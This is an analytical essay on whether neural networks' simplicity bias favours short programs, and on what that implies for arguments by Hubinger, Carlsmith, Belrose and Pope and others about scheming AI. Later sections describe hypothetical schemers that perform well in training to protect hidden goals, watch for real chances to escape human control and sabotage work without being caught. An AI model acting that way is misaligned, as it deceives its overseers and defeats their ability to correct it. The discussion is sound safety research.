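David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces short programs with large numbers of simulations. In his story, a neighbouring alien civilisation makes unjust demands, and humanity would probably win a war against it. Humans ask an AI that only makes predictions whether their president will approve of having gone to war when looking back in ten years. The AI reasons that simulations of such moments take little compute and probably outnumber the real ones. It also reasons that simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than ours, and would show it an approving president only if it advised surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrendering.

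Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by how much the decision matters there. Suppose there are a thousand simulated crises for every real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The real case should then count a million times as much as all the simulations together, and the simulators lose most of their influence. Asking the AI only for a probability leaves out these stakes.

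Counting simulations removes the need for a reference machine only if the number of cases is finite. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many real crises and infinitely many simulated ones, so someone has to decide how much weight each gets. Matolcsi finds it intuitive to give simpler universes more weight, but "very wacky" to do the same for moments within a universe. Under the second idea, creating the hottest object in the known universe would give everyone nearby more weight, because their location would become easier to describe. Lacking a better measure, Matolcsi uses description length for both, so the simulators' weight again depends on the description language.

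## Which functions neural networks treat as simple

Researchers can measure which functions a neural network favours without first choosing a description language. They set the network's weights at random many times and count how often each function comes up. Some come up far more often than others. The compression argument assumes that training favours functions with short programs, and these counts are one way to test that assumption.

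### Counting functions

A network's weights determine which function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this relationship the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings of the weights can give the same function, and some functions have many more such settings than others.

The perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, is small enough to check by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and that each weight and the bias is either 1 or −1. Of the eight possible settings of the weights and bias, three always output 0, and the other five each give a different function, such as "1 only if both inputs are 1". A random setting therefore gives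 "always 0" with probability 3/8. Ten of the 16 possible functions never appear, including "1 if exactly one input is 1".

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) contains a larger version of this exercise, with seven inputs and 3 bits for each weight and for the bias. That makes 24 bits, or 16.8 million settings, which is few enough to go through them all and count the functions.

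Larger networks have too many settings to enumerate, so Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion at random. Their network had seven inputs that were each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 neurons, and one output. The inputs have 128 combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(89r)$, so the most common one came up in about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. If the $1/(89r)$ formula holds for every function, the most common is about $3 \times 10^{38}$ times as likely as the rarest.

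### Estimating complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind many file formats, to estimate how simple the common functions are. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs in a fixed order. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each as short as possible without having appeared before. A string with many repeats needs few pieces, so it counts as simple. All the common functions had low complexity on this measure, and they fitted the bound

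$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing the function $f$ and $\tilde{K}(f)$ is its estimated complexity. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

The bound comes from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which requires that the map be much simpler than its outputs and that several inputs can lead to the same output. The bias was found experimentally. The bound does not prove that any particular map is biased, since a network that produced all $2^{128}$ functions equally often would also satisfy it. It also does not guarantee that a simple function is common.

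That finding depends on the estimate $\tilde{K}$ far more than the notation suggests. Any function of seven inputs can be written out in 128 bits, while Tromp's interpreter for his own language takes 232, so the invariance theorem guarantees nothing about how two reference machines would rank these functions. Even the order in which the 128 input combinations are listed matters. In counting order, the function that copies its first input is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well, but in a shuffled order it looks like random noise. Specifying a shuffle of 128 items takes about 716 bits, more than five times the 128 bits needed to write out any of the functions.

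Valle Pérez and colleagues say there is nothing fundamental about Lempel-Ziv complexity, and also tried other measures. One was the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, which does not depend on the order in which inputs are listed. Others measured how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Probability fell as complexity rose on all of them, so the finding does not depend on one compression algorithm. However, the measures agree only roughly and differ in which regularities they detect.

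Parity, the function that returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, can be simple by one measure and very complex by another. A short program can compute it by counting, but it is also as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any single input changes the output. The size of its smallest logical expression depends on the allowed operations. With seven inputs and "exclusive or" allowed, each input needs to appear only once. With only "and", "or" and "not", the inputs must appear at least 49 times in total, by a theorem Khrapchenko proved in 1971.

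### Weakening the bias

The counts do not show whether networks work well on new data because of their bias towards simple functions or because of some other property. To find out, one has to change the bias and see what happens. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by changing the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They used tanh instead, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Drawing the weights of a tanh network from a wider range weakens its bias towards simple functions, whereas a ReLU network's bias hardly changes.

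Strongly and weakly biased networks were trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did poorly on very complex targets.

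A moderate change in the bias has such a large effect because there are so many complex functions. Roughly $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If the probability of each one falls as $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this in the strongly biased network. If the probability instead falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total for level $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so level 100 gets about 65,000 times as much as level 20. In their most weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but random weights mostly produced complex functions.

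Larger networks behaved similarly on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs. A wider spread of weights and more layers made a tanh network worse at classifying new images. For these experiments, Mingard and colleagues replaced Lempel-Ziv with an estimate of how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the images. This is a reasonable measure for images, but a function with few boundaries near the data can still require a long program. The larger experiments are therefore weaker evidence about program length than the small ones.

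### Whether training follows the counts

If people trained networks by drawing weights at random until some fit the data, each function that fits would have its original probability, scaled up so that the total is 1. We could then use the counts to predict exactly how likely training is to produce each function. Mingard and colleagues compared this prediction with networks trained by gradient descent on the seven-input problem. The prediction matched the main trends in how complex the learned functions were, for several targets and training set sizes.

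According to a related idea, the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so gradient descent finds good ones simply because they are common. Two other studies had tested this hypothesis and reached different conclusions. One drew random weights until they fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse than trained ones. The other used much more data and supported the hypothesis.

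Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined the range in between, using networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Drawing weights blindly would take far too long, so they used a method from physics called Wang-Landau sampling. It wanders through the weight settings and keeps a record of the training and test accuracy at each one. It then steers away from combinations that it has already visited often. Once it visits all the combinations equally, the amount of steering needed for each shows how many settings have it. Some runs took three weeks. These are the test accuracies for the smallest of their three networks:

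| Data set and training images | Typical random network that fits the data | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap between the random and trained networks generally narrows as the training set grows, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed, but whether it narrows depends on how one measures it. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

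Gradient descent therefore adds its own bias, at least in these small networks with two-valued weights. The learner's prior depends on both the architecture and the training method, and counting functions measures only the architecture's contribution. Mingard and colleagues accept that the training method matters too, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

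### Changing the activation function

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) tested many more architectures with random weights. Each network took two inputs, so its outputs over a grid of points could be treated as a greyscale picture. The paper measured the picture's complexity by its frequencies, the polynomials needed to approximate it, and Lempel-Ziv compression.

ReLU networks nearly always produced smooth, simple pictures, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, reduced complexity, while multiplying signals together, as transformers do in their attention layers, increased it. Network width made no difference.

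Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. It can be trained in the ordinary way but is useless in practice. They conclude that neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. Researchers have kept the components that work, and most of those happen to favour simple functions.

Sterkenburg argues that every predictor favours what is simple in some language. By this argument, even the white-noise network has a simplicity bias. If we define the complexity of a function as $-\log_2 P(f)$, the network is biased towards simple functions exactly as strongly as a Solomonoff prior is. Sterkenburg applies this point to Mingard and colleagues. The resemblance between a network's biases and those of a popular compression algorithm is interesting and possibly important, but treating the algorithm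 as a stand-in for one universal measure of simplicity adds nothing to the explanation.

This seems right about the link to Solomonoff. The experiments are still informative, because the compression algorithm existed long before anyone applied it to these networks, and the results could have been different, as they were for the white-noise network. The experiments support the narrower claim that common architectures favour functions that are simple on a handful of familiar measures.

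Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds of data a given bias suits. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by letting an algorithm design the activation function. They represented the function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current activation function, and an outer loop moved the points to improve accuracy on held-out data.

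On image classification, an algorithm that learned activation functions, starting from ReLU, ended up with a smooth variant very similar to one already in common use, with little gain in accuracy. When the network instead had to output the digit in the same images as a number, rather than choose among ten categories, the best activation functions were irregular and made the networks both more accurate and more complex. On 16 spreadsheet-style data sets, learned activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which usually do better on such data. In a spreadsheet, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth functions makes such jumps hard to learn.

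On one image dataset, networks with different activation functions had the same measured complexity but different accuracies. A single measure of complexity therefore does not fully describe which functions these networks tend to learn.

### Parity and transformers

Language models are transformers, so a bias measured in plain feed-forward networks might not apply to them. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues) found that transformers with random weights also produce simple sequences, and that changing their components changes how simple the sequences are. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared trained transformers and feed-forward networks on a version of parity. The input has $d$ bits, half of which matter, and the label is 1 if an odd number of those are 1. The network has to discover which half matters.

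The parity of a fixed half of the input bits has a very short description however many inputs it has, but it is a standard example of a function that is hard for gradient descent to learn. With 20 bits, there are 184,756 possible halves, so specifying the right one takes about 18 bits, while a table of the function has about a million entries.

The transformers coped better with wrong labels in the training data but struggled as $d$ increased. The plain networks did the opposite, and they kept improving with more data. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias. But the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and was trained with weight decay, dropout and a lower learning rate, all of which could affect how it handles noise and complexity. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks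 would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, since no way of matching them is clearly fair.

More data sometimes hurt the transformer. One trained on 8,000 examples did better than one twice as wide that trained for twice as long on 240,000. A fixed prior over functions can't explain this. When every label is correct, extra examples rule out only wrong functions, so the right one can't become less probable. The second transformer did worse because it hadn't fitted its training data when training stopped. Increasing the number of training steps in line with the amount of data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. How soon training finds a function is therefore separate from how much weight a prior gives it.

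Paren lists several definitions of "simple" from other papers, including having few straight pieces in the decision boundary, low frequency, few parameters, and a short program. Paren expects these properties to be highly correlated except in specially constructed functions. This may well be true of most image data, but parity is one exception, and a function that requires planning could be another.

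### How the amount of data changes what is learned

A bias towards simple functions does not always lead to the simplest one, because a more complex function may predict the data better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this as a choice of the shortest message. The message first describes a predictor $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then corrects its mistakes on $N$ examples. If these corrections take an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per example, the total to minimise is

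$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Suppose a network has to classify digits as small or large, and a digit's colour usually indicates the answer. A rule based on colour might take 100 bits to describe and waste 0.5 bits per image, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per image. The colour rule gives the shorter message up to 2,250 images, and the shape rule does after that. If each image also has a watermark that identifies where it came from, a third rule could use the watermarks to waste nothing, but would take 10,000 bits to describe. That rule would give the shortest message beyond 90,000 images, but it would fail on images with new watermarks.

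Marty and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on coloured digits with watermarks, and the networks switched between features in the predicted order. They estimated $L(p)$ by prequential coding, which measures how many extra bits a network uses while learning the rule. They note that $L(p)$ depends on the learner, since a learning algorithm can have any amount of knowledge built in. This makes their theory a good account of how networks trade simplicity against accuracy, but it also makes the network the description language. A rule counts as simple if the network learns it quickly, even if its shortest program is long.

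The formula also covers Hubinger's mazes with a green arrow at the exit, where $D(p)$ is the same for the rule "go to the arrow" and the rule "go to the exit". The rule with the lower $L(p)$ wins however many mazes the designers add, unless some of them put the arrow somewhere other than the exit.

### Small weights and short programs

Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Musat proves that, for one kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function are closely related to the length of its shortest program. The network is a looped transformer. It applies the same block of weights again and again, gains one slot of memory at each step, and stops when it decides to. Its weights have constant precision, which means that every weight is a multiple of some fixed number $\delta$ and stays below a fixed maximum. The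 theorem is

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where the minimum covers all weight settings $\theta$ that compute $f$. The term $\|\theta\|_p^p$ adds up the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power $p$, so for $p = 2$ it is the sum of their squares. A weight of size $\delta$, the smallest apart from zero, adds exactly 1 to the left side. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

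The first of the proof's two parts turns a network into a program. If $N$ weights are not zero, the program lists each one's position, which takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, and its value. Together, the values take a number of bits proportional to the left side of the theorem. A fixed piece of code then simulates the network. A function that a network computes with small weights therefore has a program of about $N \log_2 N$ bits.

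The second part turns a program into a network, which stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights on a large square grid. Each nonzero weight could be in many places, so its position carries close to $\log_2 n$ bits when the program's length $n$ is very large. Two counters, one for rows and one for columns, read the grid cell by cell. Another part of the network simulates a universal machine, which runs the program.

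For a function with a complexity $K$ of a million bits, $\log_2 K$ is about 20, so the theorem's formula gives roughly 50,000 minimal weights. But the formula is only accurate in the limit. At a million bits, the terms that eventually become negligible are still large, and the grid in Musat's proof would need about 375,000 nonzero weights because of them.

The theorem cannot rank functions of similar complexity. The formula gives values less than 1% apart for functions of 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 bits, and the true minimum could differ from the formula by much more than that. The theorem also holds whichever reference machine defines $K$, so it cannot determine which function has the smaller weights if one machine makes the first function simpler and another makes the second simpler.

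It also applies only to the smallest possible weights. Musat shows that a network which minimises its training error plus a suitable penalty on its weights would, in the limit, compress the data as well as possible. Gradient descent may not find that network. No training method could always find it, because that would let us estimate $K$ to within a few per cent for every sufficiently complex function, which no algorithm can do.

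The theorem also does not explain the experiments with random weights, because those depend on how many weight settings produce a function, and the theorem concerns only the smallest one. Musat found that when the weights of very wide looped transformers are drawn independently, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost all of them never output anything. A function's complexity therefore does not determine in any simple way how often random weights produce it in these networks.

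Weight size is an uncertain guide to simplicity in practice too. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier in 27 different ways. Versions with larger weights tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Effective degree, which measures how sharply the output bends as the input moves from one image to another, predicted the gap better. This is consistent with Musat, since a trained network's weights may be far from the smallest that would compute the same function. But it means that small weights don't show that a network has learned something simple.

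### Circuits, loops and written reasoning

For networks that run through their layers once, as most do, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot on ResNets, which are feed-forward networks with residual connections. Jacot proved upper and lower bounds relating the smallest weights with which a ResNet can approximate a function to the size of the smallest circuit that can approximate it. Small weights in a ResNet therefore correspond to small circuits, which can be very different from short programs.

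In the sliding puzzle with a million positions and a fixed target, the table of best moves took 2 million bits and the planning program only 1,540. In a looped transformer, storing the program takes far less weight than storing the table. As a circuit, though, the table was almost certainly smaller than any version of the planner. The same penalty on weights could therefore favour planning in one architecture and a table in another, provided Jacot's bounds are tight enough to distinguish the two circuits.

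Fixed depth also limits what a network can compute at all. A network with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of computation on every input, so when solving a maze, it can't keep searching until it finds a route, whether the maze has ten squares or ten million. Letting the network loop removes this limit if its memory can also grow.

Generating text step by step has the same effect, because the model reuses its weights for every token and the text serves as both loop counter and memory. Several proofs show that a transformer that can write unlimited intermediate text can run any program, even with constant-precision weights. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped networks with this ability. A real model can write only a limited amount of text, so it can run only programs that finish within that limit. The result also applies to the model together with its text, since each single token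 still comes from a fixed number of layers.

### A measure that rewards tolerance of errors

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another measure of complexity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The theory applies to models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. The coefficient describes how quickly the region of good settings shrinks as the maximum allowed error decreases. With a large amount of data, Bayesian learning favours settings with a low $\lambda$ among those that predict equally well.

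Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its error is $w^2$. To keep the error below 0.0001, $w$ must lie within 0.01 of zero. If the error is $w^4$, $w$ can be up to 0.1 away, so the region is ten times as wide. The first case has a $\lambda$ of 1/2 and the second a $\lambda$ of 1/4. In ordinary statistical models, every parameter that matters adds 1/2, so $\lambda$ is half the number of such parameters, but in neural networks a parameter can add less.

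The same is true of programs. On a universal machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program, a symbol that must be right every time adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the program still gives the correct output after up to $s$ misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$. If these amounts add up, a 100-bit program with no tolerance for errors would have a $\lambda$ of 50, while a 120-bit program that tolerates one misreading of each bit would have at most 40. Bayesian learning would then prefer the longer program. The value of $\lambda$ also depends on the data, so a program can count as simpler on one task than on another. Researchers don't yet know how closely gradient descent follows this measure.

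### Simple functions and search

A bias towards simple functions would support the compression argument only if it were also a bias towards search. The experiments could not have detected a bias towards search, because they used functions of seven inputs, and any such function fits in a table of 128 bits. The planner for the sliding puzzle and the puzzle's rules together took 1,500 bits, so a search of that kind is more than ten times as long as the largest table it could replace.

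Larger experiments of the same type would still not distinguish a network that looks up its moves from one that searches for the same moves. The parameter-function map groups weight settings by what they compute, so both networks count as the same function, and $P(f)$ includes both. To find a bias towards search, researchers would have to divide the settings for a single function by how they compute it and compare the shares, which none of these studies did.

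Measuring simplicity by frequency or sensitivity might penalize search. In a maze, closing one door can reverse the best first move, so a planner's output sometimes changes abruptly when a single input changes. Such a function can be very simple by program length, but it is more complex by frequency or sensitivity than a rule such as "move towards the exit", which usually gives the same answer whether the door is open or closed. A ReLU network that favours smooth functions could therefore learn this rule first and, if it is deep enough, begin to plan only when enough of its training mazes have closed doors.

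## Simplicity arguments about scheming

Even if we knew that a network plans, we might not know what it plans for. Suppose designers train a model to collect gold coins. One possible model has collecting coins as its goal. Another has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and collects coins because it has worked out that the designers would otherwise change it before it could make any. The second model is scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to protect or later pursue a different goal. Both models get a perfect score in training, so which one training produces depends on the learner's prior. According to one well-known argument, this prior favours schemers because their goals can be simpler.

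### Three models with the same score

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, compares three models that behave perfectly in training. An "internally aligned" model has the designers' goal written into it. A "corrigibly aligned" model has an instruction for finding out the goal, such as "do what these people intend". A "deceptively aligned" model, or schemer, has some other long-term goal and does what the designers want as a means to that goal.

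Hubinger compares the corrigibly aligned model to a duckling, which follows the first thing it sees rather than hatching with a description of its mother. This instruction is short, but it fails if the duckling sees a farmer first, and an instruction that works in every case has to be longer.

Each of the three models consists of a world model, a search procedure and a goal. The models have to understand the same world and carry out the same tasks, so Hubinger assumes that they share the world model and the search procedure, and that only their goals differ in length. Suppose the shared parts take a million bits, the designers' goal takes 2,000, the corrigibly aligned model's shortest reliable instruction for finding that goal takes 300, and the schemer's goal, the simplest long-term one, takes 50. The schemer is then only 0.025% shorter than the corrigibly aligned model, but its Solomonoff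 weight is $2^{250}$ times as large. A more complicated task lengthens the designers' goal, and probably the instruction too, but not the schemer's goal.

The schemer's goal does not have to specify what the designers want, because its world model already describes that, as the other two models' world models do. The schemer works out what to do about it each time it runs. This takes time, so a speed prior penalizes the schemer.

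Hubinger doubts that designers can make much use of a speed prior, because penalising computation seems to produce models that do badly on new data. The evidence comes from translation networks of different sizes. Their error on new text was highest at about the size where a network could only just fit its training data, and it fell again for larger networks. If a speed prior favours the smallest network that fits, it favours one that does very badly on new text. But the smallest network also has the fewest parameters, a common measure of simplicity, so the experiment is equally good evidence against a simplicity prior based on parameter count.

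Hubinger's best guess is that training favours the schemer, by an unknown number of bits. A modest change to training might close a gap of 10 bits, but closing a gap of 10,000 might require designers to rebuild the whole process. Changing the reference machine might also erase or reverse either gap. If the translation constant between the two machines is 5,200 bits, the length of Tromp's interpreter in C, only a gap of more than 10,400 bits is certain to favour the schemer on both.

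### Three meanings of "simple"

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would scheme if it pursues goals, understands its own situation and was trained with ordinary methods. Simplicity arguments contribute very little to this estimate, partly because "simplicity" has several meanings.

Simplicity can mean the length of the program you would get by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith takes this to be Hubinger's meaning, and is not sure that the translation constant is small enough to ignore here.

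Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters the network uses to encode it. Training plausibly favours algorithms that need fewer parameters, because the network can use the rest to do better at something else.

"Simple" can also mean "probable". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, it takes about one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and several more to establish that he has brown hair and a dog. People who call schemers simple in this sense are only saying that schemers are likely, without giving a reason to believe it.

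Counting parameters avoids the choice of a programming language, but the result still depends on the network's architecture, as it did for the sliding puzzle. It does make the question more empirical, because once someone has chosen an architecture and a way of counting, the number of parameters a goal takes is a fact about the network.

### How much a simple goal saves

Nobody has measured how many parameters a schemer would save by having a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates two upper limits. One is based on the number of parameters a network needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth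 of the model.

The real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer has to know what honesty is to fake it. It saves only what it takes to turn that concept into a goal. To estimate this, Carlsmith imagines the world model as a database of $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, in which a goal is the address of one entry. Since 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own address, an efficient system needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal of a well-behaved non-schemer has an address of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters.

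Under Solomonoff weights, a model's probability halves with each extra bit. A 50-bit difference therefore gives odds of a quadrillion to one, even though 50 parameters out of a trillion seems negligible. Two people could agree on the 50 bits and disagree completely about how likely schemers are, because Carlsmith does not assume that probability halves in this way. In the experiments with random weights, probability fell at close to this rate for functions of seven inputs, but the experiments did not measure goals.

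A gap of 50 bits is also well below the 232 bits of Tromp's interpreter for his own language, so it does not guarantee that the schemer's goal would still be shorter on another machine. If the shared world model already contains information about several programming languages, pointers to that information may be enough to translate between them without a full interpreter. But those pointers could take as many bits as the gap.

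Renumbering the database can change which goal is simplest. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the designers' goal is at address 12,634, and some goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. Writing 12,634 in binary takes 14 bits and writing a number up to 100 takes at most 7, so one of those goals takes at least 7 fewer bits to specify. If the designers' goal swaps places with the concept at address 1, it has the shortest address. Specifying the swap takes 14 bits for the old address, plus a little code.

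Training might itself give short codes to concepts that come up often. This would make some schemers' goals simpler to specify, but it would do the same for the designers' goal and the goal of getting reward, since both matter throughout training. If training does not do this, the simplicity argument has a strange implication. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal. Training that selected only for simplicity would then produce a hydrogen-maximiser, even if all the tasks were about gold coins.

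### The price of extra reasoning

A schemer has more to work out than other models. It has to realise that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether an apparent chance to escape human control is real or a trap. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith expects the checking to be harder than deciding to play along, at least while people are watching closely. This reasoning may need extra parameters as well as extra time, and a saving of 50 parameters would not offset many.

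Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer uses to decide to play along. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and carries out at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and the decision takes at least ten. The schemer then uses at least 0.1% of its computation on the decision, while its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, using the limit of a million. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

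That comparison gives 1% of the computation about the same weight as 1% of the parameters. In the speed prior of Filan and colleagues, by contrast, only the logarithm of the running time counts. Going from 9,990 steps to 10,000 adds about 0.0014 bits, so the schemer has the higher prior probability if its goal is even one bit shorter.

The estimate also depends on the kind of model. A network that runs through its layers once has a fixed number of steps, so any it spends on scheming are unavailable for the task. A model that writes out its reasoning can write a little more, and a model with a memory can decide once and store the conclusion. Carlsmith leaves the cases of recurrent models and models with memory open, and suspects that differences this small could be outweighed by practical choices such as when to stop training. Hubinger suggests penalising average running time, for example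 by rewarding short written reasoning. This could discourage scheming on easy inputs, but on hard ones the model has to reason at length anyway.

### Counting schemers

The counting argument relies on the number of possible schemers, so it does not require any single schemer to be simple. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, whereas a model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. Most of the possible models that do well are therefore schemers, so we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith finds a weaker version more convincing, in which scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

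*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that similar reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Its example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible answers for each of the other pairs, so almost every function that fits the training data gets nearly all new sums wrong. Counting these functions would therefore lead us to predict that networks never learn to add, but they do.

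Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary gradient descent passed near many such networks and still arrived at one with 98.5% accuracy. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to prefer one. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one-half.

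In the comments, Carlsmith defends the weaker version with an example. Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. We might then learn that he recently chose golf over the cinema, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We would know that Bob has preferences, but we would still know little about his taste in food. Similarly, the network's success at addition shows that training favours some functions, but not that it disfavours schemers. If it favours simple functions, we still need to ask whether schemers are simple.

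Hubinger replied in the same discussion that we should count programs instead of functions, by feeding random bits to a universal machine. This gives the Solomonoff weights. Suppose a program for addition takes 500 bits, so that its probability is about $2^{-500}$. A table needs about 14.3 bits for each of the 992 training answers, about 14,000 bits in total. Tables can fill in the other answers in any way, but all such tables together have a probability of only about $2^{-14{,}000}$. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

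The same count can still favour schemers. Suppose the designers' goal takes 100 bits, "pursue a long-term goal" takes 60, and specifying which goal takes another 50. Each schemer is then 10 bits longer than the aligned model. But if every 50-bit string specifies some long-term goal, there are $2^{50}$ schemers, and together they are $2^{40}$ times as likely as the aligned model. One commenter pointed out that we should also add up all the models that neither scheme nor have exactly the designers' goal. Many goals may be close enough to reward to do just as well in training. Hubinger agreed that these complicate the calculation.

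Belrose replied that random bits are not neutral, since they give short programs exponentially more weight, and that there is no reason to expect neural networks to behave like universal machines. Hubinger accepts that counting functions does not work and is willing to count settings of a network's parameters instead, but thinks nobody understands these well enough yet. Such a count could favor schemers, because they can have many different goals, or count against them, because their extra reasoning needs circuits and every weight that a circuit fixes rules out some settings. If those circuits used up 1,000 bits, they would far outweigh the 40 bits that schemers gained in the example.

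The disagreement is therefore about which prior to use, and the success of neural networks does not settle it. Hubinger suggests choosing a machine whose prior generalises about as well as real networks do. This excludes machines whose priors favour lookup tables, but the remaining priors can give the same predictions about addition while assigning different probabilities to goals. If "pursue a long-term goal" takes 110 bits instead of 60, the prediction about addition stays the same, but the aligned model becomes about a thousand times as likely as all the schemers together.

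Belrose and Pope think the measured biases of networks count against scheming, and put its probability at 0.1% or less. Networks favour smooth functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. A planner's output can also change abruptly, but training can show a planner closed doors and teach it how to respond, while no training example rewards a schemer for turning on its developers. This bias does seem to be evidence against scheming, although a model that already reasons well about unfamiliar situations might not need training examples to change its behaviour in this way.

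### What selects a model's motives

More recent work separates the effects of reward from those of the prior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the idea that a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. In the post's example, a coding model gets reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model. It could earn the maximum reward by seeking reward itself, by seeking a long-term goal that requires surviving training, or by having a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests, in the right proportions. All of these motives lead to the same behaviour in training, so observing that behaviour leaves their relative odds unchanged, as with the rule and the goal that both fit a thermostat.

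The post discusses several "implicit priors" that could decide between reward-seekers, schemers and a patchwork of motives, and these priors favour different candidates. Simplicity might favour reward-seekers and schemers, since one general motive may take fewer parameters than a patchwork. Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because reward-seekers can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful, and it may favour a patchwork over both.

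The post adds another prior, what a model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins, which has little to do with description length. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some tricks that would have raised their reward. Training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs, even if the motive behind it is simple.

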